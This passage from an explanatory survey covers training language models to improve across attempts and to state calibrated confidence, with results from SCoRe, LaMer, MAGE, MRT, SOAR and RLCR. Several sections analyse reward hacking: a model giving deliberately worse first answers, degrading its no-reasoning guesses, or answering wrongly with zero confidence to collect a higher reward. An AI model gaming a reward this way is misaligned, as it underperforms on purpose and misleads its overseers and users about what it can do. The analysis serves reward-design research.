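After SCoRe training, accuracy on MATH was 60.0% on the first answer and 64.4% on the second. On the second answer, the model corrected 5.8% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4%. Training on single answers alone gave 61.8% on the first answer, so learning to correct added a net 2.6 percentage points but required a second answer for every problem.

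Both parts of the method seem to help, though the evidence is thin. The full version solved 22 more of the 500 problems on its second answer than on its first. The gain was 13 without the bonus and 11 without the first stage.

The skill also made extra computation more useful. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 first answers and 16 corrections raised it by 10.5.

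Kumar and colleagues trained large commercial models. When Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe's first stage on the small models they studied, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. Small models tend to repeat their first answer. When Qwen2.5-1.5B got the second answer wrong, that answer was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A penalty that keeps the first answer from changing therefore keeps the second from changing too. Training did not collapse when they first fine-tuned Qwen to give different second answers.

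Cho and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward that gives the first answer some credit:

$$\gamma r_1 + (r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the reward is only the improvement from the first score to the second, which drove the first score down. With $\gamma = 1$, it is the second score alone, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. With $\gamma = 2$, it is the sum of both scores, and training was unstable. The final choice was $\gamma = 0.5$.

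With that setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 45.0% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, on its first try and 54.2% on its second. A version trained mainly on the second answer solved 46.4% on its first try and 48.6% on its second. In principle, however, the reward can still favor worse first answers, because at $\gamma = 0.5$ it simplifies to $r_2 - 0.5r_1$, which rises when the first answer gets worse and the second stays the same. The first answers probably held up because the same weights produce both, so it is hard for the model to get worse at only one. A larger model that can more easily tell first answers from second ones might learn to raise its reward by giving worse first answers.

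Researchers have since applied related rewards to longer sequences of attempts, as in LaMer, and to progress within a single long answer, as in meta reinforcement fine-tuning.

### Matching the reward to the use

The sum suits a model whose every attempt matters. If a curator acts on each label as it arrives, an early mistake does as much harm as a late one, and A is the better learner over five attempts. The discounted sum suits a user who may stop at any time. If there is a 90% chance after each attempt that the user will continue, the discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.9$ is the user's expected total score. If good strategies involve exploration that lowers the score on early attempts, the designer may need to train exploration separately, as First-Explore does, even when the sum is the right final measure.

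The final score is the better reward when the model can practise without doing harm, such as in a simulator or on a scratch copy of a code repository. C's wasted first attempt doesn't matter there, but it would if it had damaged something. Norman and Clune warn that penalties have almost no effect on First-Explore's exploring policy, so a robot cook trying a new recipe could wreck a kitchen or endanger people. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the exploring policy's reward.

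A threshold fits tasks with a natural pass mark, such as writing a program that must pass all its tests. Partial credit helps early in training. Cho and colleagues found that rewarding the share of tests passed, rather than only a full pass, raised second-try accuracy on MBPP from 51.2% to 54.2%. Regret is most useful for comparing learners across tasks of unequal difficulty, if each task has a strong reference score.

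Improvement is safer as a measurement than as a reward, and developers should report it alongside the first and last scores. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, SCoRe improved the most of the four methods that Kumar and colleagues compared, by 12.2 points. But it also had the lowest first score, 52.4%, which left more room to improve. Its second score, 64.6%, was the highest of the four and is better evidence that the training worked.

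## Results of training language models to improve across attempts

SCoRe gave a language model two tries at a question, with no new information between them. Other researchers have trained models on interactive tasks, such as games and simulated shops, where a failed attempt can reveal information that helps with the next one.

### Trying again after a failure

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, up to three attempts at each task, stopping once it succeeded. Their method, LaMer, resembles RL² but uses text as its memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. It then starts again from the same initial state, with its reflections and the record of earlier attempts in its context.

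An action earns credit for the rest of its own attempt and, at a discount, for later attempts. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward from a later attempt $m$. Attempts are numbered from 0, $N$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.6. Ignoring a separate discount within attempts, a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. The reward for each reflection is the reward from the next attempt, so the model also learns to write useful reflections.

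The training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. LaMer used groups of eight trials with up to three attempts each, and ordinary reinforcement learning used groups of 24 single attempts, so the two had the same maximum number of attempts per update. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because the attempts within a trial have to run one after another.

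Jiang and colleagues tested both on three environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, MineSweeper hides mines under the squares of a grid, and Webshop simulates an online store. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tried.

| Tasks solved | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, ordinary RL | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
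| First attempt, LaMer | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| Within two attempts, ordinary RL | 43.6% | 54.9% | 74.6% |
| Within two attempts, LaMer | 52.0% | 66.4% | 84.4% |
| Within three attempts, ordinary RL | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| Within three attempts, LaMer | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt but much better by the second. On its second attempt, it solved 40% of the MineSweeper boards it had just failed, compared with 6% for ordinary RL. Jiang and colleagues think the model learned to explore in early attempts. The first-attempt score didn't fall on Sokoban, which fits this explanation because a Sokoban player sees the whole board and has nothing to uncover.

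Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a late success. On these figures, LaMer is better for MineSweeper and Webshop if a success keeps more than about 36% of its value with each extra attempt. Ordinary training is better when the first attempt needs to work.

The reflections made a large difference. When the model kept only the record of its earlier attempts, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three tries, fewer than ordinary RL did. When it kept only the reflections, it solved 56.4%, and it scored 80.5% on MineSweeper, six points above the standard version that keeps both. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give shorter, more focused guidance.

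Every retry in these tests uses the same starting position, so a MineSweeper agent that has hit a mine can avoid that square next time. That is a narrower skill than working out an unfamiliar game. LaMer still led on harder versions of the games, by about 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards.

Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, training on four types of chore and holding out two. On the held-out chores, LaMer succeeded at cooling an object 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and at placing two objects 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.0%. But the held-out chores use the same simulator as the training chores, and cooling an object in a fridge is much like heating one in a microwave. LaMer's lead was about as large on cleaning, a training chore (90.2% against 67.9%). Much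 of the advantage may therefore come from greater skill in this simulator rather than faster learning of new chores.

### Counting only the last attempt

LaMer's discount favours early success. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, chose the opposite emphasis and built their reward around the final attempt. They also used Qwen3-4B, three attempts and written reflections, but replaced each attempt's score $R_n$ with its change from the attempt before:

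$$r_n = R_n - R_{n-1}, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

Over three attempts, the changes add up to $R_3$, so, without discounting, the total is the final score. Because the first change is measured from a fixed zero, the model gains nothing by failing its first attempt.

MAGE discounts later attempts, again by a factor of 0.6, so the first score only partly cancels. That score counts in full for first-attempt actions, and the next change in score subtracts 60% of it. The remaining 40% gives the model some reward for succeeding early.

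As expected, the scores start low and end high. They are cumulative, so a task counts as solved once any attempt succeeds. On Sokoban, MAGE rose from 40.6% on the first attempt to 77.3% at the end of the test. On WebShop, it rose from 66.4% to 100% after five attempts, two more than it had in training.

In the same comparison, LaMer reached 68.8% on Sokoban and 70.3% on WebShop. Yang and colleagues ran LaMer themselves, and their results differ widely from the original 55.9% and 89.1%. When they tested a LaMer-style reward in their own system, its WebShop score rose by only 0.8 points across attempts, whereas Jiang and colleagues had measured a gain of 21 points. MAGE's large lead on WebShop could therefore depend on details of the setup as well as on the reward. On ALFWorld, MAGE and LaMer were less than two points apart.

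MAGE also applies this kind of training to games against opponents. In tic-tac-toe and a three-card form of poker, the model plays several games against one opponent and has to work out that opponent's habits. The training opponents included random players, players with favourite moves and a search program. MAGE won 67.2% of its final tic-tac-toe games against the search program, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for ordinary RL. Against a much stronger version of the program, which it had not met in training, a draw is about the best possible result, and MAGE's share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over successive games.

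At poker, MAGE and ordinary RL both scored 65.6%, which Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum. Since a model can score this well with a fixed strategy, the game can't show whether it has learned to adapt.

### Progress within a single answer

A model can also make several attempts within one long answer. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering and often change course with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively". In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) treated each stretch between such words as an attempt. To see how much a stretch helped, they interrupted the reasoning and made the model give its best answer immediately.

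Let $J_j$ be the chance that this forced answer is right after $j$ stretches, and let $J_j^*$ be the same chance for the best model fine-tuning could produce with the same number of stretches. Regret is the expected sum of the shortfalls $J_j^* - J_j$, and the progress made by stretch $j$ is $J_j - J_{j-1}$.

Qu and colleagues first applied this approach to a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. In answers with six to ten stretches of reasoning, each stretch made a correct answer more likely. In answers with 41 to 45 stretches, accuracy stopped rising and sometimes fell. Longer answers probably belong to harder problems, so the two groups are not directly comparable. But on the problems with long answers, stopping the model earlier, forcing it to answer several times and taking the majority vote was more accurate than letting it reason further with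 the same amount of computation, which shows that the model already had useful information it failed to use when it kept reasoning.

Nobody knows $J_j^*$, so training can't minimise regret directly. Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) instead adds progress to the usual reward for a correct final answer:

$$\text{reward} = r_{\text{final}} + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (J_j - J_{j-1}) = r_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(J_k - J_0)$$

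The sum doesn't reward speed, because the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose one answer's chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in the first of three stretches and stays there, while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.7 only in the last stretch. Both make 0.5 of progress, but the first has a regret of 0.9 against a perfect score and the second has a regret of 1.9.

The way Qu and colleagues carry out the training pushes the model to be quick. One version of MRT cuts each answer at the point where its chance of success peaks, keeps the shortened answers that lead to correct solutions, and trains the model to imitate them. The other stops the reasoning at a random point and compares answers given immediately with answers given after more reasoning.

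The remaining risk involves the initial term, $J_0$, which is the chance of a right answer with no reasoning. If the trained model gives the forced answers as well as doing the reasoning, training could in principle raise the bonus by making immediate guesses worse. Having a frozen model give the forced answers would prevent this by keeping $J_0$ constant.

Qu and colleagues used the same underlying model for both jobs, but two features of their method should limit this risk. The partial reasoning comes from the previous version of the model, so an update can't make one stretch look better by making the earlier ones worse. The second version of MRT also includes immediate answers in the group it learns from, and reinforces correct ones. A developer can check for the problem by comparing the model's no-reasoning accuracy before and after training.

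The accuracy gains were small. Qu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Reward for the final answer | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| MRT | 55.9% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues describe MRT's gain as two to three times that of ordinary training, a difference of about one percentage point. Both models had already learned from extensive reasoning data, so they had little room to improve.

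The savings in tokens were larger. After MRT, the second model matched its original accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, with a fifth as many tokens. Compared with training on the final answer alone, MRT reduced token use by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. A simple length penalty also shortened answers, but it lowered DeepScaleR's average accuracy to 50.8%. MRT had the lowest regret even when the models reasoned for twice as long as in training. However, it used more computation during training, and Qu and colleagues leave a comparison at equal total computation to future work.

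### Rewarding a teacher for a student's progress

Reinforcement learning stalls when a model never solves a problem, because there is no success to reinforce. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, used a reward for improvement to get past this obstacle. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The teacher writes practice problems with answers, and the student trains on them. The teacher's reward for a set of problems $X$ is

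$$R(X) = \text{accuracy after training on } X - \text{accuracy before}$$

Each set has 64 problems, and the student trains on it for ten steps of reinforcement learning. SOAR then measures the student's accuracy on a sample of hard competition problems that the original model failed in all 128 tries. The teacher never sees these problems. After each round, the student returns to its earlier weights. If the average reward stays above one percentage point, an improved student becomes the new starting point.

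Like Muslimani and colleagues' teacher, SOAR's teacher can't raise its reward by lowering the student's first score. The student's weights change in the inner loop, as in MAML, but SOAR treats the student's improvement as an ordinary reward, so it avoids differentiating through the student's training.

On held-out hard problems from MATH, a student that trained only on other hard problems solved 9.6% at least once in 32 tries. Adding SOAR's problems to its training raised this by 9.3 percentage points. Giving the student four times as many training attempts at each hard problem instead raised it by only 2.8 points. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, SOAR's gain was 4.2 points. The problems SOAR wrote for MATH and HARP also raised the solve rate on OlympiadBench, which it had not used in training, by about 6 and 3 points respectively.

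These students' success rate per try on MATH roughly quadrupled, but it started at 0.5%, so they still fail most of the time. The untrained student could also already solve some of the hard problems. It solved about 8% of them at least once in 32 fresh tries because, as Sundaram and colleagues point out, a model can fail 128 times and still have a small chance of success.

Only 33% of SOAR's problems had correct answers, though 63% were well posed. An alternative teacher, rewarded for writing problems that the student solved about half the time, gave correct answers for 55% of its problems but taught the student less. Its problems covered roughly 11 distinct concepts by one measure, compared with 28 for SOAR's, and one of three such teachers produced little or no progress. A teacher can easily achieve a moderate success rate by writing many versions of the same exercise, whereas SOAR's reward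 requires the practice to help the student with something else.

Where real problems exist, training on them may take less computation than using SOAR. A random set of 128 ordinary MATH problems helped about as much as the full training set of 6,750, and SOAR's problems recovered three quarters of that gain. SOAR's advantage is in subjects where nobody has collected easier exercises. It still has to train several students to score each set of problems, and Sundaram and colleagues name this computation as its main limitation.

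### Larger models and less familiar tasks

The tests of LaMer and MAGE mostly used new examples of the games they had trained on. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained on five games, including Wordle, Hangman and Blackjack, and tested on two others. Its method, ORBIT, gives the model three attempts, rewards the number of successes and doesn't prompt for written reflections.

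On the third attempt at an unfamiliar maze, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 55% of the time after ORBIT, 45% after ordinary RL and 22% with neither. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the figures were 59%, 21% and 27%. These results are better evidence of transfer than the ALFWorld result, but ORBIT's larger gain over ordinary RL was on Mastermind, which resembles Wordle. In both games, the player guesses a hidden sequence and learns how close the guess was.

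ORBIT's advantage in the maze came only partly from exploring more. After failing its first attempt, the ORBIT-trained model visited 4.7 new places on its second, compared with 4.1 after ordinary RL and 1.6 before training. Because ordinary RL alone produced most of this increase, ORBIT probably helped more with using what the model had found.

Third-attempt scores rose as model size increased from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model roughly matched GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's leading models, although the largest model's own first-attempt score sometimes fell. To compare sizes, Lin and colleagues used the version of each model that had the best third-attempt score during training, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen the version in advance.

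A model that retries one task can still succeed by remembering its mistakes on that task. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a series of different tasks in the same environment and let it update its notes after each one. In one game, the model crosses a frozen lake using buttons marked A to D, and each new environment assigns the four directions to the buttons at random. The map changes from task to task, but each button's direction stays the same, so only knowledge of the environment carries over. The training gives each task or update credit for its own reward and for the rewards of later tasks.

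Before training, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 18% of first tasks and 28% of fourth tasks. After training, it succeeded on 45% and 76%. Some of this improvement is greater skill at the game, but the gain from the first task to the fourth also tripled, from 10 percentage points to 31. The training helped in an unrelated simulation of computer terminals too, but the model did no better on later tasks there than on earlier ones, so that improvement can't have come from learning across tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tasks in each series had too little in common.

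They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on three more technical environments: discovering the equation behind a physical system, controlling a system with unknown parameters, and finding low-cost routes across a grid. In the grid, the untrained model did worse on later tasks than on the first, so its own notes and the costs it had uncovered hindered it. After training, it did about as well in all three environments as Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger model run at low reasoning effort and without this training. The training can therefore make up for a large difference in general ability on the tasks it covers, though this comparison doesn't measure how much Qwen3.8-Max would gain from the same training.

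In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tried a related method, training its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash to use a teacher's comments on its mathematics. The teacher can be a copy of the same model that has seen the solution and been told not to reveal it. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the allowed turns and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for answering sooner.

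With several turns of feedback, the trained model came close to the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of difficult problems, while training on single answers helped only slightly. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, matched its ordinarily trained version on the first answer and outperformed it by more with each further turn. Training on mathematics also improved later attempts at programming problems. In tests of untrained models, a check for leaked solutions flagged only 0.3% of cases. However, the models learned to use good advice, which is easier than identifying their own mistakes.

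Small models may gain more from this training because they adapt poorly without it. Many of the environments are also games that reset instantly and are scored automatically, and most trials last only a few attempts. A programmer's assistant, by contrast, might work on the same code for months with no clear score and make early mistakes that it can't undo.

Ordinary models can already use experience in more realistic settings. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks, including software repairs, database problems and work across several apps. The best method of keeping past attempts in the model's context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, without first training the model to learn from them. Meta-learning would have to beat 49.4% to be worthwhile on such tasks.

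## Writing a reward for calibrated confidence

LaMer, MAGE and ORBIT reward a model for succeeding, regardless of how confident it was. A designer who also wants reliable confidence has to make it part of the reward, because a *correctness-only reward*, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, encourages guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training reinforces the guess.

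Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Nature* in 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe the scoring that Kalai and colleagues put forward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

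$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ on average, so the model should give it. One that is 70% likely to be right earns $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain.

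A model trained with a fixed penalty for wrong answers learns only one confidence threshold for answering. A wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a trivia game, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that adapting to a different level of harm generally means retraining the model or choosing another. Stating the threshold in the prompt might avoid this, but *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when a model was trained with a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each question, its refusal rate barely responded to the threshold in the prompt. If the model instead states a probability with each answer, users can apply their own thresholds, but the designer then needs a reward for the probability itself.

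### Proper scoring rules

Let $q$ be the probability the model states, and let $a$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two best-known proper scoring rules are

$$\text{Brier: } (q-a)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log: } -a\ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

Lower is better for both, so a reward subtracts them. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

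The stated probability affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. The expected log score is also lowest when $q = p$.

Other penalties that look reasonable can reward exaggeration. One is the absolute gap between $q$ and $a$, whose expected value is $p + q(1-2p)$, a straight line in $q$. When $p$ is above one half, the line slopes downwards, so stating 100% gives the lowest expected penalty. For the same 70% answer, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

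The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier score is still about 1, but the log score, which has no upper limit, rises to 9.2.

The experiments below train language models on separate questions, with no inner loop. In meta-learning, a designer could apply the same rules to the query set after the model has adapted, or to every prediction while it learns.

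### Why calibration error makes a poor reward

Researchers usually report calibration as *expected calibration error* (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, often into ten bins, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers it holds.

Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. The first always states 60% confidence. The second states 90% on half its answers and 30% on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, although the first model's confidence is as uninformative as the moth classifier's constant 80%. The Brier score distinguishes them, at 0.24 for the first and 0.15 for the second. So does AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.50 for the first model and 0.81 for the second.

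Training on ECE would give a model no reason to learn the more useful behaviour, and always stating 60% is easier because the model only has to learn its average accuracy. But if the questions become harder and accuracy falls to 30%, that model's ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. ECE is also computed over a group of answers, so the credit for one answer would depend on the others in its bin, whereas a proper scoring rule scores each answer separately.

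### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

A proper scoring rule is not enough by itself either. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined it with a reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

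$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer stated at 100% earns 1, and a wrong answer stated at 100% earns −1. A wrong answer stated at 0% earns 0. If the model states its true chance of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This is never negative and rises with $p$, so an honest attempt earns at least as much as a deliberate mistake, and a better answer always earns more. Damani and colleagues proved that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is correct.

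RLCR is closely related to the penalty from Kalai and colleagues. Imagine scoring one answer under every threshold at once. Under each threshold below the stated confidence $q$, the answer counts, and under each threshold above $q$, it is an abstention. If threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, the totals are

$$\text{right: } \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$$

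These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that other continuous, non-negative weights also give a reward that doesn't favour deliberate mistakes, as long as the total for a right answer is finite. A designer whose users need very reliable answers could put more weight on high thresholds.

### When a wrong answer earns more

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the designer doubles the calibration penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

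$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. The wrong answer earns more whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*.

They also worked out which rewards avoid it. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Their definition of a safe reward requires that

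- higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one;
- stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward;
- the expected reward for an honest answer never falls as its chance of being right rises.

They prove that a smooth reward meets all three requirements exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \ \text{ for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

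The last condition is that a right answer at zero confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Under RLCR both earn 0, so the condition only just holds. With the doubled penalty it fails, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0.

The log score fails more badly, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, and no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it. Damani and colleagues had already noted that their guarantee requires a bounded rule. Tan and colleagues worked around this by shrinking the log penalty to about a fifth of its size. The reward is then safe for confidences above 0.5%, and in their tests accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

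They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. In the modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two source paragraphs at random, which made some questions much harder. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
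|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to about zero on every dataset. The doubled Brier penalty had the same effect on DeepMath. With that penalty on the modified HotpotQA, the model lost about 15% of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of its right answers to hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up when it is probably wrong. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

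However, the doubled penalty did almost no damage on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model usually gets wrong, so a developer who tested it only there would have concluded that it was harmless. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when a model will learn to exploit the loophole.

A designer can choose a safe reward that discourages overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Under the Brier score, overstating confidence by 20 percentage points is penalised as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues also built safe rewards that penalise one error more than the other, and models trained with them generally became more or less overconfident as intended.

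### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence score. They also tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

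| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, its calibration error was less than half that of correctness-only training.

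The results for the model trained only on correctness are what one would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Its ECE matches its error rate on both HotpotQA (37%) and the other datasets (46%), and its AUROC is 0.50. Its ECE on HotpotQA is lower than the original model's because it gets more answers right, not because its stated confidence is more informative.

The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but separated right from wrong answers less well on the other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68. In a second experiment, with training on mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. However, the classifier requires running a second large model, which takes a lot of compute.

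Most of RLCR's benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. It means the model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. When Damani and colleagues asked the same question several times, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

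*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list several answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score. If only one answer can be right, a formatting reward also discourages confidences that add up to more than 100%.

In a medical diagnosis test where several conditions could be plausible, a list of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average. Three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained 0.65 and used 2.7 times as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The list is therefore more useful to a doctor deciding which tests to order than to someone who will read only the top answer.

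### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR's guarantee applies to the best possible model, not to models still in training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. It considers a model that is overconfident on average but tends to be more confident when it is right. Making this model's right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it.

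In their proof, $J_{\text{acc}}$ is expected accuracy, $J_{\text{cal}}$ is the negative of a calibration loss $\ell$, and $\phi$ is the confidence attached to each response. The inner product of the two gradients, using a measure of distance suited to probability distributions, is

$$\big\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}},\, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \big\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, \phi)$$

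For an overconfident model, raising average confidence $c$ increases the loss, so $\partial\ell/\partial c$ is positive. The covariance between correctness and confidence is positive by assumption. The inner product is therefore negative, so a small step towards one goal moves the model away from the other.

The calculation holds accuracy fixed when deriving the calibration gradient. In practice, giving more right answers also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be weaker than calculated. The calculation also doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, because two goals can share a best solution and still conflict before training reaches it.

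A combined reward can also interfere with reasoning in a simpler way. Suppose a model finds the same correct solution twice but states 95% confidence the first time and 20% the second. RLCR gives the two responses rewards of about 1.00 and 0.36. The training algorithm applies each reward to the whole response, so the same reasoning gets very different credit depending on the stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the tokens that state the confidence only for calibration. With Qwen3-8B, DCPO averaged 60.8% on five mathematics tests with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues combined the two rewards but kept the rest of DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

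When both models had to state a confidence, the RLCR model's accuracy was less than one point below the correctness-only model's 57.4% in the same tests. The correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, about four points above the RLCR model.

Three papers from September and October 2026 repeated the comparison: *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues), *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee). The table also includes the earlier results. All the tests resemble the training tasks. The models rewarded only for correctness also had to state a confidence.

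| Source | Model and tasks | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
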